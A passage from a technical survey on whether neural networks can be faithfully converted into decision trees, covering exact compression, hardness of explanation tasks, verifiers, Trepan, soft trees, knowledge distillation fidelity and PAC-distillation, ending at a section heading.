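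*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) presents a much faster method for finding stable units, which never switch between on and off. It relies on the fact that showing that a unit switches is easier than proving that it never does, because one input that turns it on and one that turns it off are enough. The method first runs the training data through the network and rules out every unit that has been both on and off. The solver then repeatedly looks for an input that puts as many of the remaining units as possible into a state they have not yet been in, which rules out those units too. When the solver proves that no input can produce a new state, all the remaining units are stable.

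The earlier method solved separate problems for every unit, but this one solves a single problem. It was 83 times faster at the median on MNIST and 183 times faster on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Serra and colleagues enlarged the networks until, for some configuration, most of the MNIST runs took more than three hours. The largest networks had two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100. In sufficiently large networks trained with a penalty that were as accurate as those trained without one, they could remove about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they could remove up to 56% of the connections. They could again remove almost nothing from networks trained without a penalty.

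They also compared the exact method with a common heuristic that removes the connections with the smallest weights first. The exact method proved that some connections were harmless to remove even though their weights were so large that the heuristic would have removed them only after 99% of the others. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to whether the network's function depends on that weight.

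For networks too large for the solver, Serra and colleagues considered using only the first step and treating every unit that never changed state on the training data as stable. Only about 1% of these units changed state on the test images. But the result is no longer guaranteed to agree with the original network, because other images might make more of them change.

Exact compression shows that a solver can work with the complete behaviour of a trained network, but the result is another network. Removing 15% of a classifier's 200 hidden units leaves 170, and nobody can follow its calculations on 784 pixels. Compression also makes the equivalent oblique tree smaller, since a unit that never switches needs no test. But removing 30 units only reduces the number of conceivable activation patterns from $2^{200}$ to $2^{170}$, which is still far too many.

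### The worst case is hard for both models

Checking whether a tree matches a forest is NP-hard, as section 2 explained, and the same logic puzzle shows that this is also true of networks. Suppose the features are yes-or-no answers, coded as 1 and 0, and one of the puzzle's conditions is that $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is false. The hidden unit

$$\max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1 - x_3))$$

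outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such unit per condition can add up the failures and output class 1 only if there are none. As with the forest, a tree with the single leaf "class 0" is then faithful exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast way to check even this tiny tree would solve every such puzzle.

So worst-case hardness does not separate the two models if we ask only whether the problem is hard. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, make a finer comparison. They call a model interpretable if a computer can produce explanations of its outputs efficiently, which is not the same as a person being able to read it. A tree with a million leaves can pass their test without being transparent. They study five tasks, each of which concerns the model's output for one particular input:

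- **Sufficient features:** check whether the values of some chosen features guarantee the output, whatever the other features are.
- **Smallest sufficient set:** find the fewest features that guarantee the output.
- **Smallest change:** find the fewest features that would have to change to alter the output.
- **Counting:** calculate the share of all settings of the other features for which the output stays the same.
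- **Shapley values:** divide the output among the features according to a rule from game theory, on the assumption that the features are independent.

When features are yes-or-no answers, checking whether an axis-aligned tree is faithful to the original model means performing the first task once for each leaf. Each leaf fixes some of the answers, and the tree is correct at that leaf exactly when those answers guarantee the leaf's class in the original model.

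In the table below, "fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that no known method is always fast.

| Task | One tree | A fixed number of trees | Any number of trees | One ReLU network | Linear models needed for hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient features | fast | fast | hard | hard | 2 |
| Smallest sufficient set | hard | hard | hard | hard | 5 |
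| Smallest change | fast | fast | hard | hard | 2 |
| Counting | fast | fast | hard | hard | 1 |
| Shapley values | fast | fast | hard | hard | 1 |

For trees, every row shows a gap in difficulty between a single model and an ensemble. Even finding the smallest sufficient set, which is already hard for one tree, falls into a class of problems believed to be harder still for many trees. Neural networks have no such gap because one can quickly combine several networks and their vote into a single larger network, so a single network is already as hard to explain as an ensemble.

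Bassan and colleagues show that all five tasks remain hard for tree ensembles even when each tree's size is limited to a constant, because the difficulty comes from the number of trees.

### What "few trees" means

The results for a fixed number of trees rely on algorithms whose running time grows roughly as $m^k$, where $k$ is the number of trees and $m$ is the largest number of leaves in any of them. There are at most $m^k$ ways to choose one leaf from each tree. Each choice either defines a box in which the forest's output is constant, or is impossible because two of the leaves have contradictory conditions.

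Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer can go through easily. A hundred trees with three leaves each have the same total number of leaves but give about $5 \times 10^{47}$ combinations. So "fast" in the table describes how computing time grows with the size of the trees when their number is fixed. It gives no useful limit on that time for a typical random forest of 100 trees. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend using a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations have to be computed.

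With linear models, by contrast, an ensemble of just two is enough to make some tasks hard. The subset sum puzzle shows why. The task is to determine whether any numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, given 14, 23, 31, 45 and 52 and a target of 76, the answer is yes, because 31 and 45 add up to 76. Five numbers allow only 32 selections, but each additional number doubles the count. To turn the puzzle into an ensemble, let each yes-or-no feature represent whether one of the numbers is selected. One linear model outputs 1 if the total is at least 76, and the other outputs 1 if it is at most 76. If the ensemble outputs 1 only when both models do, it outputs 1 exactly when the selected numbers add up to 76.

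A ReLU network needs only two hidden units for this. With $t$ as the total of the selected numbers, the network

$$\max(0,\ t - 76) + \max(0,\ 76 - t)$$

outputs zero exactly when the total is 76. It is built like the two-unit network in section 3, which was easy to convert into a tree. That network accepted any real numbers as inputs, so a solver could examine its four activation patterns one at a time with linear programming. Here the inputs must be 0 or 1, and the difficulty lies in finding a valid selection within a pattern. The puzzle is also hard only when the numbers have many digits, so it does not prove that a network with two hidden units and coarsely rounded weights is hard to check.

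Step 5 of the argument treats forests as the easier case, and these results give it some support that Vidal and colleagues did not have in 2020. A small number of trees is provably easier to analyse than a small number of weighted sums, and hidden units are built from weighted sums. But the forests people normally use have many trees, and for these the first task is as hard in the worst case as it is for networks.

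### Why forests are easier in practice

When an algorithm builds a tree from a forest, the tests it might need are known in advance. Vidal and colleagues can restrict their search to the thresholds in the forest, and ten trees of depth three contain at most 70 of them.

A network gives no comparably short list of tests. With two hidden layers of ten units, the first layer supplies ten oblique tests. Each unit in the second layer can have a different test for every activation pattern of the first, adding as many as 10,240 more, and the boundary between the classes can also differ from one pattern to the next. Even this list may not contain every test that the smallest oblique tree would use. One can move a threshold on a single feature to the nearest grid line without changing any output, but an oblique test can also be tilted to infinitely many angles.

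Boxes are also easier to work with than the pieces that oblique cuts produce. Two numbers per feature describe a box, however many cuts produced it. The dynamic programming in section 2 saves time because different sequences of cuts often lead to the same box. Oblique cuts produce pieces with a growing number of sides, and different sequences rarely produce the same piece, so dynamic programming can reuse much less.

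A forest is also easier for the solver to handle. *Free Lunch in the Forest*, which prunes ensembles exactly, encodes each tree with one on/off variable per level of tests, so ten trees of depth three need 30 variables. Once the solver has chosen a compatible leaf in each tree, the centre of the resulting box is the counterexample. This encoding also has no equivalent of the bounds $U$ and $L$, which can make the search through a network slow.

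### Proposing a tree and looking for a disagreement

The pruning algorithm in *Free Lunch in the Forest* alternates between proposing a smaller ensemble and searching for an input on which it differs from the original. One could try to build a transparent tree from a network in the same way:

1. Find a small tree that agrees with the network on a finite list of inputs.
2. Ask a solver for an input on which the tree and the network disagree.
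3. If it finds one, add it to the list and return to the first step. If it proves that none exists, the tree is faithful.

This would be useful if it worked, because the list might need only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *Free Lunch in the Forest* pruned boosted ensembles of 50 trees, and its faster method called the solver an average of two times on one dataset and 47 times on another.

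For a forest, the loop must end if the proposed trees use only the forest's own thresholds, because the grid has finitely many cells (section 2). A network has no such grid, so this argument does not apply to it.

If the network has continuous inputs and a slanted boundary, and the proposed trees are axis-aligned, the loop cannot end, because no such tree is faithful to the network (section 3). Each new counterexample can add a step to the staircase, but the solver will always find a disagreement in one of the remaining triangles.

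The loop will end if the solver is allowed a tolerance, so that it ignores any disagreement where the network's score is within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold between the classes. For example, if a network has the score $x_1 - x_2$ on the unit square, its boundary is the diagonal. A staircase of $n$ equal steps makes mistakes only where the score is at most $1/(2n)$ away from zero. With a tolerance of 0.05, ten steps are enough, and with 0.005 it takes 100.

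Even if an acceptable tree exists, the loop may never find one, because it could keep moving a threshold by ever smaller amounts. The loop must end if the thresholds come from a fixed grid fine enough for the tolerance. There are then only finitely many ways for a tree to classify the inputs, and each counterexample permanently rules out at least one. The final tree provably agrees with the network except on close calls, which an auditor might particularly want to know about, as with the pruned forests in section 2.

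Every ReLU network has an exact oblique tree, but a finite list of inputs never determines the angle of a boundary precisely. The loop might try a line that is tilted slightly too far, find a counterexample between that line and the true boundary, and then try a slightly better line, repeating this without ever reaching the exact one.

The algorithm can use the network's weights to ensure that the loop ends. Each counterexample has an activation pattern, and the formula in section 3 gives the exact affine function for every input with that pattern. If the algorithm adds this whole piece to the tree, the next counterexample must have a new pattern, and the number of patterns is finite. A solver could fill in the missing branches of a RENTT tree in this way, by searching for inputs that have no path. But the loop could take as many rounds as there are patterns that occur, and the finished tree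 might have millions of leaves, like the one for forest cover.

### How large a network a solver can check

Programs called verifiers try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given set, or to find a counterexample. A common property is that the network assigns an image the same class when each pixel changes by at most a small amount. An annual competition compares verifiers under common rules and time limits.

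*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. For larger ones, it calculates linear bounds on what each layer can output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into cases, such as a unit being on or off, and calculates tighter bounds for each. The method runs efficiently on graphics processors. It also handles sigmoid units and other curved functions, which have no exact mixed-integer encoding with finitely many constraints. A verifier can therefore sometimes prove a property of a network that has no finite equivalent tree.

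The same program won again in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 3,618 test problems on networks that range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Some of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
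| ViT | small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CORA | image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TLL Verify Bench | networks with a special lattice structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGG-16 | image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |

VGG-16 was also among the benchmarks in 2025. The organisers set these sizes as challenges, and a program scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. Some VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are thousands of times smaller than VGG-16, but their designers still had to make them unusually shallow and narrow, and replace one type of layer, because transformers are hard to verify.

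Even for a small network, a proof may not hold when a computer runs the network. Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, which can change the class of an input close to a boundary. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, and Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly, but they still can't settle every borderline case, because the result may depend on the software that runs the network.

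Verifying a property near one image is also a much smaller task than checking a transparent tree against a network, because the tree's leaves cover the entire input space. In the vision transformer benchmark, each problem lets each of 3,072 values move up or down by up to 1/255 of its range, which covers less than one part in $10^{6000}$ of the space of possible images. The exact compression experiments did cover the whole space, and the widest networks they reached had 1,600 hidden units.

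## What do heuristic methods do, and how closely do their results agree with the network?

Heuristic methods run the network on many inputs and fit a simpler model to the outputs, without proving anything about the inputs they did not try. They can therefore handle networks far too large for the solvers in section 5. In an early experiment on four small networks, decision trees with about ten tests agreed with the network on 86% to 96% of new cases. Agreement can be much lower on harder tasks, and many papers report only how often the simpler model is correct, not how often it agrees with the network.

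### How Trepan grows a tree

Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of data because each test divides the examples between two branches, leaving only a few for choosing the tests near the bottom of the tree. A trained network removes this limit because it can label any number of made-up inputs. Craven and Shavlik used this idea in Trepan, an algorithm they described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996).

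Take the lender's network and the 1,000 applicants from section 1, and suppose that the 20 applicants with incomes of 40 or less all have debts below 90. With the settings that Craven and Shavlik used, Trepan would proceed as follows:

1. It runs the network on every applicant and records 970 approvals and 30 refusals. It also estimates how incomes and debts are distributed, treating the two as independent.
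2. It looks for the single-feature test that best separates the two classes. "Income at most 40" picks out 20 of the 30 refusals and no approvals, which is better than "debt above 90", which picks out only ten.
3. It tries to improve this test by adding conditions. Trepan's tests can have the form "at least $m$ of these $n$ conditions hold". The test "at least one of: income at most 40, debt above 90" separates all 30 refusals from all 970 approvals.
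4. For each of the two branches, it makes up random applicants who satisfy the branch's conditions and runs the network on them. If it becomes confident that at least 95% of such applicants get the same output, it ends the branch with a leaf.
5. Otherwise, the branch joins a queue. Trepan always expands the branch where it expects to gain the most agreement, which it estimates as the share of all inputs that reach the branch times the share of those that the tree gets wrong. If fewer than 1,000 records reach a branch, it makes up applicants to fill the gap before it chooses a test.
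6. It stops when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 tests.

On the branch where neither condition holds, an "approve" leaf is correct for every possible applicant, because the network approves everyone with an income above 40 and a debt of at most 90.

The network doesn't refuse every applicant in the other branch. About a third of the applicants that Trepan generates for this branch have debts of around 95. Because Trepan draws incomes independently of debts, some of these applicants earn more than 90, and the network approves them. If a tenth of the lender's applicants earn that much, approvals make up about 3% of the branch. This is within the 5% tolerance, so Trepan ends the branch with a "refuse" leaf.

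The finished tree has one test and agrees with the network on all 1,000 records. But it refuses an applicant with an income of 150 and a debt of 95. The network gives this applicant a score of 110 − 50 = 60 and approves the application. If 30% of the applicants earned more than 90, approvals would make up about 10% of the branch, and Trepan would add another test.

### Where the guarantee is lost

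Step 4 removes the guarantee. Trepan's queries found applicants the tree would get wrong, but the stopping rule allowed those errors. Even if it allowed none, a sample in which every case has the same class would not rule out an exception elsewhere in the branch.

Like Trepan, the fast method for forests in section 2 picks its tests by sampling. A solver checks every leaf of the forest method's tree, so poorly chosen tests make that tree larger but never wrong. In Trepan, poorly chosen tests can also make the tree wrong, because the limit of 15 tests may stop its growth while some branches still contain both classes.

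Using a solver in step 4 would not make Trepan exact for most networks with continuous inputs. Trepan's tests count conditions on single features, so its boundaries still run parallel to the axes. They cannot match a slanted boundary exactly (section 3), so the process would never finish. The counting tests do help with yes-or-no features, though. The majority vote of 21 bits needs 705,432 leaves in an ordinary tree, but Trepan can represent it with the single test "at least 11 of 21".

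A method can also avoid choosing tests greedily. Vidal and Ferry point out that the solvers used to find optimal trees for a dataset would work just as well with the network's outputs in place of the true labels. This would give the best possible tree of a given size for the inputs in the dataset, but guarantee nothing about other inputs. Guarantees about inputs outside the dataset need further assumptions, as in *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), whose algorithm also uses the network's internal structure.

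### How closely Trepan's trees matched

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units. They compared its trees with those from C4.5, a standard method that learns from the true labels.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | Trepan's fidelity | Fidelity if errors were unrelated | Tests in Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
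| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84.4% | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, although the difference on the promoters dataset was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 tests and Trepan's had 10, though some of Trepan's tests combine several conditions.

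The promoter data show why accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity. The task is to decide whether a DNA sequence is a promoter, a stretch where a cell starts to read a gene. The tree's accuracy is only three points below the network's, yet the two disagree on 14.3% of the sequences. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, so the network alone is right on about 8.7% of the sequences and the tree alone on about 5.7%. Most of these differences cancel out in a comparison of accuracies.

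Fidelity also needs a baseline, because two accurate models agree on most cases simply by both being right. The second-last column of the table uses the two accuracies to give the agreement expected if the tree's errors were independent of the network's. On heart disease, Trepan's tree is far above that level, so it has clearly learned the network's particular behaviour, including many of its mistakes. On promoters it is only five points above. Even that gap may overstate how much the tree learned from the network, because models trained separately on the same data tend to find the same cases difficult.

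### Sampling from a fitted distribution

Trepan can make up unrealistic cases because it treats features as independent. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data. One component might cover young applicants with low incomes and small debts, and another older applicants with high incomes and mortgages. Features are still independent within each component, but the mixture can capture how they vary together.

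The algorithm then grows an axis-aligned tree. For each branch, it draws a fixed number of new cases that satisfy the branch's conditions, labels them with the original model, and finds the test that best separates the classes. It expands the branch with the largest improvement and repeats until the tree reaches a chosen size. Because it samples directly within a branch, it never runs short of cases. The older method by Breiman and Shang, mentioned in section 2, discards generated cases that do not reach the branch. If one case in 1,000 reaches it, collecting 1,000 cases takes about a million draws.

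Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree converges, but what it converges to is easy to misread. Let $T^*$ be the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples, and $\hat T$ the tree it builds with $n$ samples per choice. For any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, a large enough $n$ ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\,] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

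where $P$ is the fitted distribution. The original model does not appear in this inequality. More samples bring the result closer to the ideal greedy tree, which may itself be a poor match for the network.

Consider a network that outputs class 1 when exactly one of two features is positive, with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on zero. Wherever one places the first test, each side still contains equal amounts of both classes. No test gives any improvement, so the ideal greedy procedure stops at a single leaf and agrees with the network half the time. Three tests would match it exactly. (The theorem excludes exact ties like this one, and in practice sampling noise would break the tie and let the tree grow.)

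Convergence makes the trees more stable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one forest that predicted diabetes risk and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 samples per choice, 52% of the corresponding nodes were the same, and with 20,000, 67% were. For Breiman and Shang's method, the figures were 22% and 25%. So even with the better method and 20,000 samples, two trees from the same forest differed at about a third of their nodes, and someone who read only one tree would not know which parts were due to chance in the sampling.

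### The same heuristic on forests and networks

Bastani and colleagues also applied their method to both a forest and a neural network on each of several datasets, so results for the two can be compared directly. They compared the method with CART, a standard tree-growing method, trained on each model's outputs for the original training data. The wine results come from a shorter workshop paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), where the trees had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves).

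For classification they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's cases that the surrogate finds with how often it is right when it names that class. The lender's one-test tree from section 1 finds 20 of the network's 30 refusals and refuses no one else, so its F1 score for refusals is 0.80, although it agrees with the network on 99% of applicants. For tasks with a numerical output they used the mean squared difference, where lower is better.

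| Dataset | Measure | Forest, their method | Forest, CART | Network, their method | Network, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Wine origin | F1 | 0.938 | 0.890 | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Car fuel economy | squared difference | 2.29 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.59 |
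| Student grades | squared difference | 0.40 | 0.64 | 4.27 | 5.10 |

On the four classification tasks, the surrogates did not consistently match either forests or networks better. They matched the forest better on two tasks, the network better on one, and both equally well on breast cancer. The difference was small for fuel economy but larger for student grades, where the surrogate typically missed the forest's prediction by about 0.6 points on a 20-point scale and the network's by about 2.1.

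This comparison is small, with only 97 patients in the prostate data. Five of the wine networks had an F1 score of at least 0.955 on the true labels and the rest scored at most 0.741, so a difference in fidelity on the wine data may reflect bad training more than the type of model. Still, if non-linearity made networks much harder to imitate than forests, one would expect lower fidelity for networks in most rows. Forests have a large advantage in exact conversion, but it mostly disappears when a small tree only has to agree with the model on typical cases.

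### Trees with soft tests

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, train a tree in much the same way as a network. They fix its size in advance and adjust all the tests together by gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error. An ordinary test sends each case left or right, so a slight change to its threshold usually changes nothing, and gradient descent has nothing to follow. A soft test sends each case right with a probability that varies smoothly:

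$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constant of test $i$, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from section 3, and a larger $\beta$ makes the test sharper. These are oblique tests on all the features at once. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability $P_\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$, which holds a fixed probability $Q_{\ell k}$ for each class $k$. Training reduces the mismatch between the leaves and the target probabilities $T_k$, with each leaf weighted by the chance of reaching it:

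$$-\sum_\ell P_\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q_{\ell k}$$

The targets carry more information than a class label does. If the network gives an image an 80% chance of being a 3 and a 15% chance of being an 8, the tree can learn that the two digits look alike. Training tended to get stuck when tests sent nearly all inputs the same way, so a penalty discourages such tests.

To classify a case, Frosst and Hinton use only the leaf with the highest probability and offer the tests on its path as the explanation. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then involve every test in the tree. Even with a single path, a reader may have to compare leaves across the tree to see why that leaf was the most likely, because its path can include a branch that a test made less likely. Suppose the first test gives the right branch a probability of 55% and the left 45%. If the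 right branch then splits evenly and the left splits 90% to 10%, the most likely leaf is on the left, with a probability of about 40%.

| Dataset | Depth of tree | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with the network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 positions | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Capital letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

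These figures are all accuracies. Frosst and Hinton do not report how often the tree agrees with the network, but the accuracies limit how often it can. On MNIST, both models are right on at least 95.97% of the images and disagree on at least 2.45%, the difference between their accuracies, so they agree on between about 96% and 97.6%. On the letters, agreement is between 76.9% and 85.1%, so the tree differs from the networks it learned from on at least one letter in seven. The MNIST targets also mixed the network's outputs with the true labels, so that tree was not trained purely to imitate the network.

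A tree of depth 8 has 255 tests, and on MNIST each test has a weight for each of the 784 pixels. Displaying the weights as an image sometimes shows what pattern a test detects, such as the strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. This helps, but the test is still much harder to understand than one on income and debt.

### Students that could match the teacher but don't

A small tree may disagree with a network because it is too small to represent the same function. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ruled out this explanation in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* by using student networks with the same architecture as the teacher. Such a student could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights.

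Distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs, worked in an easy case. Researchers trained a small network on 200 MNIST digits, then distilled it into a second network with the same architecture, using hundreds of thousands of extra images. The two agreed on more than 99% of the test images. But with ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 generated images. When they distilled a group of five such networks, the best of many training methods reached 86% agreement.

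As a check, Stanton and colleagues measured how well each teacher agreed with students of another, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did, so much of the measured agreement came from the models classifying the same images correctly.

They then looked for the cause. Larger students barely helped, and results were similar with other architectures, a larger image collection and a text task. More varied training images raised agreement on new images only slightly. The student often failed to match the teacher even on the images it was trained to match. With the most heavily altered training images, agreement on them was only 60%.

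Stanton and colleagues attribute the disagreement between student and teacher to optimisation. In a simpler experiment with ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. They also started students at a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up at most a quarter of the blend, training settled on a solution that disagreed with the teacher on many images. At three eighths, it reached the teacher's solution, with nearly 100% agreement. A student that matched the teacher therefore existed, but training found it only when the starting weights included a large share of the teacher's.

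This kind of failure has little to do with step 1 of the argument, because the student was exactly as non-linear as the teacher. It also doesn't directly apply to Trepan, which does not use gradient descent. Soft trees are trained by gradient descent, so they could have this problem in addition to being too small.

They also found that closer agreement did not always make the student more accurate. When teacher and student had the same architecture, the student was sometimes better than the teacher, which is possible only if it does not copy the teacher exactly. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) revise this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by giving students less data than the teacher had. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, students reached about 35% accuracy when trained on the true labels and 61% when trained on the teacher's outputs. With all the data, distillation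 added only two percentage points. Across different amounts of data, larger gains in accuracy went with larger gains in fidelity, so agreement with the teacher does seem to matter when data are scarce. Fidelity still never reached 100%, which is consistent with the earlier result.

### Logic networks as students

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, use a newer kind of student, the differentiable logic network. It first turns each numeric input into yes-or-no answers, such as whether income is above 40. Layers of logic gates then combine these answers two at a time, for example "A and not B". For each class, the model counts how many of the gates assigned to it are on, then predicts the class with the highest count.

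Gates and wires are all-or-nothing choices, so training replaces each with a weighted blend of candidates that gradient descent can adjust. Training alternates between choosing the gates and choosing the wires, then keeps only the strongest candidate for each. Imitation is again only part of the aim, because the training objective combines agreement with the teacher's probabilities and agreement with the true labels.

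Suh and Jha tested four distillation methods on 20 tabular datasets, using networks with 128-unit hidden layers as teachers. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Five of the datasets show the range of results. The last column is calculated from the accuracies, with each class weighted equally.

| Dataset | Teacher | Logic network without distillation | Main distillation method | Best of four methods | Teacher and best student must disagree on at least |
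|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 97.0% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 75.5% | 21.5% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 19.5% |
| Liver | 79.3% | 59.4% | 64.0% | 74.9% | 4.4% |
| Heart | 83.8% | 79.7% | 79.7% | 86.6% | 2.8% |
| Hepatitis C | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 2.2% |

Suh and Jha report that distillation helped on every dataset except Stroke, but they used the test results to pick the best of four methods for each dataset. Their main method, which tunes the distillation settings together with the architecture, beat the undistilled logic network on ten datasets, tied on two and did worse on eight. The improvement of over 15 points on Liver came from a different method, which they ran with a single random seed. Distillation therefore helps on some datasets, but it is hard to predict which.

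They do not report fidelity. The table gives only lower limits on the disagreement, so we can't tell from it how much larger the true disagreement is. On Heart, the student is more accurate than its teacher, so it cannot be an exact copy.

Some of these students are small enough to read. One for hepatitis C uses four of the 12 features. Suh and Jha trace its decision for one patient, whom it classified as diseased by eight counts to seven. Two of the conditions in favour of disease were nearly identical, since one was that a liver enzyme was above 40.16 and the other that it was above 40.62. The best student for Letter needs about 250 operations, counting each comparison or logic step as one, and is still far less accurate than its teacher.

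### Other recent measurements

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tests whether deeper networks are harder to imitate, the question that bears most directly on non-linearity. It adds hidden layers to networks on five datasets and fits surrogates to their behaviour near individual cases. Linear surrogates lost fidelity fastest as depth increased. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three hidden layers, while trees with soft tests retained fidelity better. The paper attributes the ordinary trees' results to their axis-aligned tests, which fits the staircase problem in section 4. This is some evidence that depth makes imitation harder, but it concerns small neighbourhoods, and the decline depends on the surrogate as well as the network.

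The broadest recent comparison, *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), covers only random forests. It tested 12 methods on 67 datasets and 11 simulations, and none was best at everything. For classification, inTrees, which extracts rules from the forest's own trees, did best overall, but training an ordinary tree on the forest's outputs was a useful alternative. For numerical outputs, the strongest general method was SLIM, which puts a small additive model in each leaf and so can fit a slope without a long series of threshold tests.

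Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether the surrogates used the same features as the forest, and the methods that best matched its outputs did not necessarily best match its use of features. Part of the reason is that CART tries every threshold of every feature when growing a tree, so a feature with many distinct values has more chances to look useful by luck. A surrogate can then give prominence to a feature that matters little to the original model.

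A single tree may also miss patterns that a few trees together would catch. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) groups similar trees in a forest and represents each group with one tree. On real datasets, choosing existing trees from the forest generally gave higher fidelity than building new ones, but the new trees had fewer leaves.

Researchers also still distill networks into decision trees. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a tool that shows people a decision tree distilled from a network and lets them rewrite its rules. The paper describes the tree as a "faithful proxy decision tree", although distillation doesn't guarantee that the tree is faithful to the network. CoExplain also converts the rules people write into an equivalent network.

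## When can a small and faithful model be recovered from a network?

A small faithful model can be recovered if one exists and something narrows the search for it. No method can do this for every network, because some functions, such as those in section 4, have no small tree. But a network trained on a particular task may have learned a rule that fits into a tree with four leaves, even if the network has thousands of units. Other networks are small enough, or have few enough inputs, to convert exactly.

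### Distillation that uses the weights

The methods in section 6 mostly use the network's outputs. But anyone who wants to replace a network usually has its weights too, and can look at what the hidden units do. Enric Boix-Adserà bases a theory on this access in *Towards a theory of model distillation*. He defines PAC-distillation, which adapts the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework for learning from examples.

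The algorithm receives a network $f$ from some family $\mathcal{F}$ and a sample $S$ of inputs from an unknown distribution $D$. It has to output a model $g$ from a family $\mathcal{G}$ of simpler models. It succeeds if, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ and every distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S}\Big[\ \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,g(x) \neq f(x)\,] \le \epsilon\ \Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The inner probability is one minus the fidelity. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm must reach a fidelity of 99% for at least 95% of the samples it might receive.

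PAC-learning has the same goal, but the algorithm receives only sampled inputs and their labels, not $f$ itself. Distillation is never harder than learning, because a distillation algorithm can run the network to label the inputs and then learn from them.

It can also need much less data. Boix-Adserà proves that if both families are finite or countable and $\mathcal{G}$ contains arbitrarily good copies of every model in $\mathcal{F}$, then $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ samples are enough, up to a constant factor, however complicated the models are. That is about 300 samples for the values above. If $\mathcal{G}$ contains no such copy, finding the best available approximation can take far more samples, and for some families no finite number is enough. Even when a good copy exists, the proof does not supply a fast algorithm for finding it.

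### Rules that depend on few features

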